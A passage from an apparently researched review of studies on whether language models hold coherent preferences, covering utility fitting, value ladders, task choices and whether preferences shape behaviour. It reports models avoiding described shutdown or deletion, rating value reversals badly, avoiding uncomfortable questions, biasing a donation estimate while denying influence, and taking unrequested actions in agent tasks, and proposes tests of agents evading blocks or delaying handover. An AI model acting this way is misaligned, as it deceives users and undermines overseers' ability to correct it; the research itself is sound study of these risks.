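$$N = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

The exchange rate between Japanese and American lives depends on the gap, which measures how much the model favours one country, and the slope, which measures how strongly its preferences respond to the number of lives. With a slope of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 produces a rate of ten to one, and widening the gap by 0.35 doubles it. With a slope of 0.1, a gap of only 0.23 also produces a rate of ten to one. A model that responds weakly to the number of lives will therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it only slightly favours one country. That would still be a fault, but a different one from valuing a Japanese person ten times as much as an American.

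### Rewriting a model's utilities

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B vote on each question as six citizens, with profiles based on US census data. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose each option as often as the assembly did.

The small model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before this training and 90.6% after it. The test questions were new pairs of outcomes, but the model had almost certainly seen nearly all of those outcomes in training, because the whole experiment used only 373 outcomes in 12,746 questions, or about 68 questions per outcome. The model's preferences among political policies also became less biased, which is better evidence that the training generalised.

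The training target may not have been coherent. A separate group of six simulated citizens voted on each question, and even a fixed group can vote in cycles, as the company directors did. The model's match with the assembly therefore shows that developers can change its stated preferences, but not that the new preferences fit a single utility function.

### Changes of wording

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell objected in 2025 that the values a model states change with the wording and framing of the questions. If so, a utility function fitted to a model's answers may describe only how the model responds to one questionnaire.

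Mazeika and colleagues tested several changes to the prompts on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors and odd punctuation, rephrased the question, changed the labels from A and B to pairs such as Red and Blue, and placed the question after a long software-engineering log. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

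This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, but a strong correlation over the whole list can hide changes that matter. Most of the correlation comes from large differences, such as between an asteroid impact and a new kayak. Even with a correlation of 0.95, the utilities under one wording would typically differ by about 0.3 standard deviations from those predicted from another wording. If the standard deviation is 1 and the slope of the curve for lives is 0.5, an error of that size nearly doubles or halves an exchange rate. The objection therefore weakens the claims about particular lives more than the claim that models rank outcomes in a stable order. All the versions also forced a choice, so they couldn't show whether a model would have declined to rank the lives.

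### Value ladders

Ajayi and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new options. They started with the same list of outcomes, which they count as 510, and removed those they couldn't make gradually better or worse, such as outcomes that only named a sum of money and laws that either pass or don't. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each remaining outcome into a seven-step ladder by weakening one desirable property three times and strengthening it three times.

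Ajayi and colleagues give the example of a ladder about human happiness, where the alternative is saving one alligator from death. The win rates below are invented to show how the scoring works, but they dip in the same two places as the real results for GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Step | What a person feels for ten minutes | Invented win rate against the alligator |
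|---|---|---|
| 1 | A faint flicker of contentment | 10% |
| 2 | Slight pleasantness | 25% |
| 3 | Mild, low-key happiness | 60% |
| 4 | Happiness (the original outcome) | 40% |
| 5 | Notably strong happiness | 70% |
| 6 | Happiness equal to their best moments | 85% |
| 7 | Happiness beyond anything before | 80% |

The first dip implies a cycle. This model usually prefers mild happiness to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to ordinary happiness. If it also prefers ordinary to mild happiness when comparing them directly, then

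$$\text{step 4} \succ \text{step 3} \succ \text{alligator} \succ \text{step 4}.$$

The second dip violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires a better option to win at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative. It doesn't imply a cycle, because steps 6 and 7 both beat the alligator, and a dip produces a cycle only when the win rate falls below 50%. Ajayi and colleagues count both kinds of dip as failures.

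They compared each step of 100 seven-step ladders with 30 fixed statements, running ten trials in each order. This gave 4,200 answers per ladder and about 420,000 per model. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement produces one curve, and their main score, strict monotonicity, is the percentage of these 3,000 curves that never go down.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. But strict monotonicity averaged only 59.5% over 16 model configurations. The table shows how strict monotonicity changed with reasoning, in which a model works through a question before answering.

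| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Mistral Small | | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, and the smallest gained the most. It made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse, so it isn't a general remedy.

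Model size made no consistent difference to coherence. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Ministral 3B did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more coherent, though they didn't test this.

These results weaken the claim that coherence grows with scale, but they don't overturn the correlation that Mazeika and colleagues found. Only one model family came in several sizes, and it had just three. Their earlier study included much weaker models, some with as few as 500 million parameters. Coherence may rise quickly among models that can barely follow the question and then level off, which would fit both sets of results.

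### How much the ladder score can tell us

Strict monotonicity is a severe test, because a curve fails if it dips at any of its six steps. If each step had the same independent chance of a dip, the average pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 8% of steps went down. The same calculation gives about 4% for the best model. Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely the best-fitting curve without reversals matched each set of win rates. The average R² was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. This measure is too generous, since a curve that falls steadily from step 1 to step 7 would also score 1.

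The main score is lenient because it counts a flat curve as a pass. A model that always answered "A" would have curves that stayed flat at 50%, so it would score 100% for strict monotonicity. Its poor performance within ladders would reveal the problem.

Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest on strict monotonicity, but its average curve was nearly flat. Only 58% of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest rate of any configuration. Flat curves could be coherent, since someone might value saving a life above any amount of happiness. But the model passed the monotonicity test on many of these curves without having to put the steps in order.

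The lowest score, 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, is also hard to interpret. This model has had no fine-tuning, and Ajayi and colleagues take its score as support for the idea that base models contain many possible characters and that later training selects among them. In their appendix, they attribute the low score to curves that run in the wrong direction, but their one-sided test for a rising trend was significant in 87.4% of this model's curves. The other 15 configurations average 62.8%.

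The repeated trials provide less information than their number suggests. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick its most probable next word nearly every time, so when a model answers without reasoning, the ten trials in one order will mostly give the same answer. Each pair then has, in effect, two observations, one for each order, and a changed answer in one order can move the win rate by 50 percentage points. The trend test treats the trials as independent, so it makes the trends look more certain than they are.

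Some dips may also come from how the ladders are written. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to check 146 ladders and kept 100. To keep a ladder, they required GPT-5.5 to prefer the intended step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and to put all seven steps in the right order. This selection partly explains why the tested models also agreed with the order so often. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to check whether each step changed only the intended property. Only 9 ladders clearly passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ladders unless they failed another check.

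In the happiness ladder, for example, step 4 is the short original sentence, while steps 3 and 5 describe the feeling in detail. A model that favours specific descriptions could therefore value step 4 less than step 3. Unlike step 6, step 7 mentions involuntary laughter or tears. A model that ranks the steps correctly in direct comparisons would still contradict itself in these cases, but the cause could be the wording rather than the model's values.

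Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest scores on personal freedom and religion, and suggested that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But they had only three ladders for personal freedom and one for religion, which is too few to support that conclusion.

Their prediction test is closer to their original concern about trust. For each ladder, they fitted a simple model to 80% of the pairs, using the step and the identity of the fixed statement, and predicted the other 20%. Given one trial in which the language model chose the ladder statement and one in which it didn't, the fitted model ranked them correctly 91.8% of the time. This fell to 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the step labels, so the strength of the desirable property helps predict choices that weren't used in the fit. That is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to know roughly what a model will choose,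 even though many of the curves contain a dip.

### Penalties for the model itself

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used a game with consequences for the model that were described but never carried out. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, with the goal of earning as many as possible. But picking 3 brings a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion, human oversight or the loss of computing power. In another version, picking 2 brings free time. The researchers varied the strength of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and ran 50 trials at each strength.

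They tested eight models on six kinds of consequence, for 48 combinations. Only five (10.4%) met their standard for meaningful preference coherence. In one, the model's choices changed gradually as the penalty grew, and in the other four they switched at a threshold. (The paper's introduction gives 8.3%, which matches the four threshold cases alone.) Another 17 combinations showed what the researchers call a weak trade-off, and 26 (54.2%) showed none.

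The label "weak" can be misleading here. As the threat of deletion grew, GPT-4o went from one extreme to the other in how often it chose 3, but this result was classified as weak because the change wasn't steady enough. With 50 trials at each threat strength, a true rate of 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so chance alone can cause small reversals. These reversals count against a result much as they would under a strict monotonicity test.

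A model that always picks 3 shows no trade-off, but its preferences can still be coherent. It may rank points above everything else, as its instructions told it to. Claude Opus 4.1 ignored most of the penalties but stopped picking 3 as soon as there was any threat of deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept picking 3 until the threat reached 5 out of 10. Both patterns fit a consistent ranking. Mikaelson and colleagues mostly measured whether models weigh these consequences against points, which is a narrower question than whether their preferences are coherent.

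### Choices between investments

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave 12 models choices between portfolios, each described only by its expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. For seven open-weight models, the researchers read the internal scores that determine the probability of each letter. For the others, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers. They corrected for position bias by swapping the labels, except when testing for that bias.

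The models were very consistent. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. On triples where the first two choices implied an order, the third choice agreed with it 95.7% to 100% of the time for 11 of the 12 models, and 85.7% of the time for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

A simple utility function also fitted the choices well:

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. Take a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 10% and 30%. A model with β below about 0.0057 will choose the second. Qwen 3 8B, at 0.003, should therefore take the riskier portfolio, and Ministral 3 8B, at 0.011, should take the safer one. For the open-weight models, this function explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the difference between the two letters'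 scores. That is stronger evidence of a common rule than a fit with a separate utility for each of 500 outcomes, because it has far fewer numbers to adjust.

The same models failed a test of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If someone adds a third portfolio that is worse than both others, say with a 4% return and a standard deviation of 35%, the odds of choosing the first over the second should stay the same. The researchers turned the change in log-odds, *D*, into a score:

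$$I = \frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}}.$$

A score of 1 means the odds didn't change. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a 17% change in the odds, down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15.

However, the index gives decisive models lower scores for the same shift in utility. In the fitted results, a one-point difference in utility changes Gemma 4's log-odds by 1.48 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.04. If an irrelevant option shifted the utility difference by one point in both models, Gemma would score 0.37 and Llama 0.98. Buchanan and Foster find that the order of preference stays relatively stable while its strength changes, so the failure affects actual choices mainly when two portfolios are nearly equal. Tests that show only two options at a time can't detect this failure.

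### Why the results disagree

The tests differ in which options they use and what they count as failure.

| Test | Options | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles | Pairs from 500 varied outcomes | A three-way cycle | Under 1% for the largest models |
| Ladders | Seven similar statements against 30 others | Any dip in a curve | No dip in 59.5% of curves |
| Penalties | Points against consequences of increasing strength | No response, or an unsteady one | 5 of 48 combinations passed |
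| Portfolios | Two options described by numbers | A choice against the implied order | 0% to 14.3% of triples |
| Extra portfolio | The same two options plus a worse one | A change in the odds | Average scores from 0.122 to 0.92 |

The same model could pass the cycle test and often fail the ladder test. Suppose a model has a fixed utility for every outcome, and these utilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. When it compares two outcomes, it misjudges the difference by an amount that depends on the pair, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcomes in a random triple are usually far enough apart that these errors don't change its choices, so only about 0.1% of triples form a cycle.

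If the model is given a ladder whose steps are 0.2 apart, it will put two steps in the right order about 99% of the time. But when it compares the seven steps with the alligator, each comparison has its own error, and some of these errors are large enough to reverse neighbouring steps. If the win rates are precise enough to show every reversal, only about 59% of the curves will have no dip. These figures are close to the published ones, even though the model's preferences have not changed.

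This calculation shows that the cycle result and the ladder result are compatible. It doesn't prove that real models work this way, and some of the ladder failures are probably more serious. Current models have a fairly stable ranking of very different outcomes but are less reliable when the differences are small or the options are new, so calling them simply coherent or incoherent leaves out where they make mistakes.

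### From stated choices to goals

Mazeika and colleagues report several results that are more directly relevant to goals than the cycle count is. They trained linear probes, simple statistical models that take a network's internal activations as input, to predict an outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So these models internally represent something like an outcome's value. But a probe can find information that a model never uses to choose its actions, so this doesn't establish that the representation guides behaviour.

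The researchers also tested whether models value some things as a means to others, using 20 scenarios with two starting states and two possible endings. For example, hard work might bring a 70% chance of promotion and little work a 20% chance. If promotion has a value of 1 and no promotion has 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and working little 0.2. More capable models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers reversed the odds so that hard work made promotion less likely, so the pattern wasn't automatic. The result suggests that models connect the value of an action with its likely effects, as an agent that plans would need to. However, a model would also produce this result if it had read that hard work and promotion are both good.

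In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, instead of choosing between A and B. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore have some predictive power in a different format, although the models still only had to name an option.

The rankings give mixed evidence about whether the models are dangerous. Larger models generally disliked outcomes in which an AI gains power through coercion. But they also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially when the reversal was large. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a decline in corrigibility, or willingness to accept changes to one's values, though they note that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes. A more innocent explanation is that a large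 reversal means coming to prefer something the model now considers much worse, such as an asteroid impact over a fall in poverty. A model with good values should rate that future badly, whether or not it would resist retraining.

Mikaelson and colleagues tried to find out why some models avoided the penalties in their game. A model might avoid deletion only to keep earning points, so they added a sentence saying that this was the final round, which should eliminate avoidance for that reason. The results didn't consistently follow this prediction. This counts against a purely strategic explanation, though the researchers ran only ten trials at each penalty strength. The results don't show that the models prefer to survive, because they may instead have learned to treat deletion as something to avoid in any story about an AI.

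Stated preferences are also fairly easy to change. The experiment with the citizens' assembly is one example. In another, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen attitudes to risk, and its portfolio choices closely matched both. Neither experiment tested whether the model would then pursue different outcomes when given tools and a long task.

Stated coherence is therefore useful evidence that a model evaluates descriptions in a stable way, and it helps predict the model's other answers. It is weak evidence of goal-directedness, because a model can say which painting it would save without having any disposition to save it. None of these tests blocks a model's route to an outcome it ranks highly and observes whether it finds another.

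## Choices the model must carry out

People tend to say they would pay more for something than they actually do. Economists therefore trust a choice more when it has consequences, because a careless or flattering answer then leaves the chooser worse off. Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. They offer the model two tasks and instruct it to write "A" or "B" on the first line, then do the task it picked.

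Choosing a task has much smaller consequences for a model than for a person, who can spend an unpleasant afternoon on the wrong job. The model gains and loses nothing that lasts beyond the conversation, and nobody knows whether it finds any task unpleasant. If it writes "A", the only consequence is that the rest of its response has to be task A. This is still an improvement on a stated choice, because a model that picks a list of words and then sorts it has acted on its choice, if only for a few hundred words, whereas it can rank a fall in poverty above a new kayak without ever doing anything about either.

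It isn't clear whether having to do a task changes which one a model picks. Testing this would require extra trials in which the model names a task and then stops. None of Wang and colleagues' three designs includes such trials.

Another option is to make the model pay for its choice. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes agents that read letters and earn coins, and sometimes have to give up coins to read what they prefer. The paper acknowledges that some models may only have been choosing between larger and smaller payments. If payment explained all the choices, every model should have taken the larger payment every time, and they didn't. But a model that had misunderstood the game would also sometimes have taken the smaller payment.

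### What 20 models chose

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. In the first experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, for example 20 items or 40. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). At the same output length, models usually picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This gap grew with capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 (p = 0.10) among the nine that never do.

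Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but a tendency to avoid mistakes would produce the same pattern. The tedious tasks have right answers, unlike a joke about an acronym, and the prompt forbids showing any working. A model with a 1% chance of error on each temperature conversion would get a list of 80 all right 45% of the time, but a list of 160 only 20% of the time. If models also avoided long lists they could convert perfectly, tedium would be a better explanation.

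The second experiment used 180 real questions from Quora and 20 artificial ones. To make the artificial questions, the researchers let models write on any topic, then had Llama 3.3 70B invent questions that would prompt similar essays. Nearly every model preferred the artificial questions to all nine categories of real ones. Wang and colleagues describe this as seeking leisure, but a plainer description is that models choose to write what they would have written anyway. The agreement between the two settings is good evidence of a stable disposition, but it doesn't show that the model values free time.

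They also scored features of the questions in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. One feature, "uncomfortable truth", marks questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. A high level of this feature lowered a question's score by 310 points, which means a model would choose that question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. All 20 models showed a strong aversion to such questions. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy because they think models have stopped flattering users openly and now avoid subjects where honesty would hurt.

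That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Users rarely offer a model a second question to answer instead, and a model that picks the easier of two questions may still answer the harder one honestly when asked only that one. The scores also rely on each model's own labels, and a model might label a question as uncomfortable partly because it tends to avoid such questions. In that case, the label would not explain the avoidance.

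The third experiment used 180 assignments from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work tasks. Models favoured professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate. They agreed with each other less about work than about questions, with a median correlation between two models' rankings of 0.53 for industries and 0.79 for question categories. The researchers cut off every response to a work task after 300 tokens to save money, so they saw models start the work but not finish it. The models could not have known about the limit when they chose.

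### Capability, coherence and position bias

Wang and colleagues then tested whether more capable models had fewer preference cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for stated choices. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. In the table, the ordinary correlation uses the size of the differences between models, and the rank correlation uses only their order. A negative correlation means more capable models had fewer cycles.

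| Choices | Models included | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | All 20 | −0.67 (p < 0.01) | −0.65 (p < 0.01) |
| Questions | 14 without strong position bias | −0.60 (p = 0.02) | −0.43 (p = 0.13) |
| Work tasks | 13 without strong position bias | −0.25 (p = 0.42) | −0.22 (p = 0.48) |

A model counts as strongly biased here if it would pick a particular position at least 76% of the time between equally attractive options. Some biases were far larger. On work tasks, for example, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 257 to 1. Because the researchers put the options in a random order, a model with a bias this large will produce cycles in about a quarter of its triples, as choosing by coin toss would.

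Wang and colleagues regard the unfiltered results as more representative. They argue that it shouldn't matter whether cycles come from position bias or from an inconsistent utility function, because the choices are incoherent either way. This is right for some purposes. For example, a seller who controls the order of the offers can exploit a shopping agent that always takes the first one, and the harm to the agent's owner is the same whatever the cause.

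But it is a poor argument for a claim about preferences. A model that always picks whichever task comes first has no preference between the two, even in Wang and colleagues' thin sense of the word. They also remove position bias before calculating how strong a model's preferences are, so one of their two main trends includes the bias and the other excludes it. Anyone who wants to know whether a model ranks the tasks consistently should remove the bias from both.

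Dropping the biased models is a crude way to do that. With only 13 models left, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the result for work tasks is compatible with a strong trend or with none. Keeping every model and showing each pair in both orders would be better. *Social Priors* (2026) does this with Wang and colleagues' prompt, and also lets the model opt out of both tasks.

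Even the clear trend on questions may not come from capability. The six lowest-scoring models all answered without reasoning, while the six highest-scoring ones could all reason first, and models that reasoned had much smaller position biases. Release date also predicted cycles about as well as the index did (−0.69), so anything developers changed over those years could explain the trend. Every triple also contained three different kinds of question, and models tend to distinguish sharply between kinds, so the result is only weak evidence about choices between similar options.

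### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with its major models. According to *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), the cards assess the welfare of Claude models partly through their task preferences. Wang and colleagues list three cards that report revealed preferences, those for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. These cards cover five dimensions of a task: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

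The Claude 4 card turned pairwise choices into Elo scores, as *do llms have stable preferences* explains in an independent repeat of the method. The card gave doing no task a score of zero, so a task's score shows whether the model would rather do it than do nothing. If a task scores −100, the model would choose it over doing nothing only 36% of the time. A forced choice between two such tasks would record a preference for one of them without showing that the model would rather do neither.

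These tests help identify which tasks a model avoids, but an Elo score is a poor measure of coherence because its calculation assumes a single ranking. If a model firmly prefers task A to B, B to C, and C to A, the three tasks would receive similar scores, as they would if the model were indifferent. The cards also cover only Claude models, so they can't show whether a preference is common across the industry or specific to Anthropic's training.

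### Stated values and actual decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared the values that models report with the values that their decisions imply. They described patients to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5, and asked for a decision. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Separately, the researchers asked it for the probability *p* that the patient had the condition. The expected costs of the three decisions are then

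$$\begin{aligned}
\text{diagnose:}&\quad (1-p)\,c_{\text{false positive}}\\
\text{rule out:}&\quad p\,c_{\text{false negative}}\\
\text{defer:}&\quad c_{\text{defer}}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a false positive carries a penalty of 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.5. If the probability of illness is 10%, ruling it out has the lowest expected penalty, 0.4. At 30% deferring is best, and at 60% diagnosing is best. Yamin and colleagues inferred the penalties that best explained the models' decisions. They also asked the models what penalties they assigned, and checked how often each set of penalties matched the decisions.

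| Model | Match with stated costs | Match with costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. But they could adjust only three numbers, so this advantage probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 58 percentage points. A high match still doesn't show that a model weighs the costs carefully. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and a very low cost of deferring will match nearly all of those decisions.

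The implied costs were also unstable. When Yamin and colleagues put the model's own probability estimate into the prompt, the match rose to between 85% and 100%, but the implied costs changed and the models deferred less. This suggests that the models' priorities were not very settled. Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, though sometimes too far. In a minority of cases, it moved them in the wrong direction.

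These decisions are revealed preferences only in a loose sense, since nobody's care depended on them and the model had nothing to do afterwards. The same is true of *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in detailed scenarios. The gap between the two depended heavily on the answer format. Letting models answer neutrally about abstract values made the two value rankings agree much more, because it removed weak preferences from the comparison. Letting them answer neutrally in the scenarios pushed the correlation to around zero or below, because many models then kept answering that the options were equal or that it depended. Part of any reported gap may therefore come from requiring models to choose when they have no preference.

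*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a gap in a setting where the players had more at stake. In one-off questions about dividing payoffs, models gave considerable weight to their partner's payoff and the environment. In strategic games, judging by their choices, they gave less weight to both. Consistent answers to the one-off questions could therefore mislead someone trying to predict how an agent will negotiate.

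### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested directly whether coherent preferences motivate a model. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving people of various nationalities or adopting various policies, and fitted utilities to the answers. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the choices passed tests of transitivity.

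The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. For every high-ranked outcome, the researchers ran a matching prompt with a low-ranked outcome. Three language models judged each pair of texts without being told which outcome each was written for. If the models cared about the outcomes, the texts written for high-ranked outcomes should have won more often.

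| Comparison | Share of wins for the first | Clear effect, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which allows only a small average effect. A wider gap in utility didn't increase the effect, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The models were capable of better work, because they produced it when simply urged to do well. A ranking can evidently determine a forced choice without giving a model any reason to write a better essay. This is some reassurance about the unequal exchange rates between lives that Mazeika and colleagues reported, since the models here didn't work harder to save people of the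 nationalities they ranked higher.

Zhou and Ackerman also found that models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. These texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause, even though the researchers had already removed outright refusals. Developers probably train models to avoid helping such causes, so the weaker writing may be a milder form of refusal. But the outcome still affected the quality of the models' work, so the main result can't be a general rule that outcomes have no effect on it.

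Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found a similar split in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They measured how five leading models ranked 72 entities that could receive donations, then varied which entity would benefit from the model's work. The models' donation advice closely matched their rankings, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. This is unsurprising, since asking a model where to donate is nearly the same as asking which entity it prefers. All five models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they ranked low.

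Slama and colleagues found mixed evidence that models perform better when a preferred entity would benefit. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, two models were slightly more accurate when this was the case, one showed signs of the opposite pattern, and two showed no relationship. The largest reported difference in accuracy was between 88.9% and 89.5%. On longer tasks, which involved web research and hacking challenges, they found no significant effect, but they caution that they used only ten entities and could have missed a small one.

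Wang and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that models may try less hard at tasks they dislike. However, Slama and colleagues varied who benefits from a task, not how much the model likes it. A direct test would assign models the long lists of temperatures they avoid, then compare their accuracy with that of a model that chooses such lists and is equally good at arithmetic.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that preferences affect behaviour. In one test, a user asks how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentions a bet. If the estimate is above a certain number, the user will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Other trials reverse the rule. Most models gave different estimates depending on which answer would help the good cause. In one example, the good cause would get the donation if the estimate was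 below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that the bet had no influence.

When the researchers reverse the rule, the model has to change its answer to get the same result, and it often does. This looks more like goal-directedness than anything a cycle count measures. Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. They note that many of the biases are small and don't claim that models pursue these values everywhere.

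These results could be consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's. A model can decide the giraffe bet by choosing a number, whereas writing a better essay only improves the chance of winning a competition. Preferences may affect behaviour mainly when the answer itself determines the outcome. The results could also differ because the bet sets a good cause against a bad one, while many of the competition prompts offered two good causes.

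### Predicting conduct in long tasks

The safety argument also requires a model's coherence score to predict what it does in a long task, such as whether it takes unauthorised actions or resists correction. None of the studies described so far tests this. Slama and colleagues state that they did not examine hidden agendas or resistance to being overridden. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment shows that coherence isn't enough to produce extra effort, but it doesn't show whether less coherent models behave differently, because all the models they tested were highly coherent.

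*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies departures from assigned work. Some models gave up their place in a queue for computing time to help another model, to the detriment of their own jobs. Others added protections for a model they were supposed to experiment on, such as a tool that let it leave. Nobody had asked for these choices, and they had real effects on the task. But they depended on context, including how the prompt labelled the other model, and the paper doesn't relate them to a coherence score.

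Wang and colleagues came close to having the necessary data. Besides the forced choices, they gave each model "free time" with a terminal and web access, in sessions of up to ten turns. The models' activities were harmless. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models tended to use their tools more (correlation 0.65).

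Comparing these two sets of results would not show whether coherence affects activity, however, because capability correlates with both cycles on the questions (−0.67) and tool use (0.65). Even if coherence had no influence on activity, cycles and tool use should correlate at about −0.67 × 0.65 = −0.44, which is almost statistically significant with 20 models. A researcher who did not control for capability could easily mistake this for evidence that coherent models are more active.

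A better experiment would start by measuring coherence, presenting each pair in both orders, letting the model decline to choose, and testing the ranking on new options held back from the first measurement. It would then give the same models a task lasting several hours. For example, an agent might divide a computing budget between two projects, with instructions to keep the shares equal and ask before changing them. One project would serve an outcome the model ranks near the top, and the other an outcome it ranks in the middle. Partway through, the researchers would block the favoured project's account. Later they would tell the agent to stop and hand over its work.

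The researchers would record whether the agent moved money without permission, looked for a way round the block, or delayed the handover. They would also run a version in which both projects serve middle-ranked outcomes. They need this comparison because an agent that breaks rules equally often in both versions may just be careless. If it breaks them more often when its favoured outcome is at stake, its preferences are probably affecting its conduct. The coherence score would be a useful warning if, among equally capable models, this difference were larger for the more coherent ones.

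A test with 20 models would probably be too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, researchers would need about 47 models, or several versions of one model that differ in coherence but not in capability. They should also check whether the score predicts behaviour better than asking the model what it would do, because *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats the question of when such self-reports predict behaviour as an open problem.

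Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with. Wang and colleagues think this matters less in their own experiments, because there is no obviously right answer to whether a model should prefer metaphors to Roman numerals. But an agent that notices a blocked account and an order to stop can much more easily guess what the researchers hope to see. If the more coherent models were also better at noticing the test, their good behaviour throughout it could hide a real connection between coherence and resistance.

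## Consistency of errors across repeated runs

If an agent moves money without permission, a single run can't show whether it would do so again. It may make the same transfer every time, as an agent with its own goal might, or it may make an unrelated mistake on the next attempt. To tell these apart, Hägele and colleagues run a model at least 30 times on each task and calculate its error incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance. For a set of tasks, they divide the total variance by the total error, which also includes the squared bias.

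The calculation is easiest when each result is a pass or a fail, as with the unit tests programmers use to check code. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, a model that passes a test with probability *p* has a total error of 1 − *p*, of which (1 − *p*)² is squared bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance. The table gives the averages for three invented models on 100 tests.

| Model | Failures | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
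|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely wrong, but erratic | Every test, in 5% of runs | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |
| Often wrong in the same way | The same 40 tests, in every run | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0% |
| Rarely wrong in the same way | The same 5 tests, in every run | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0% |

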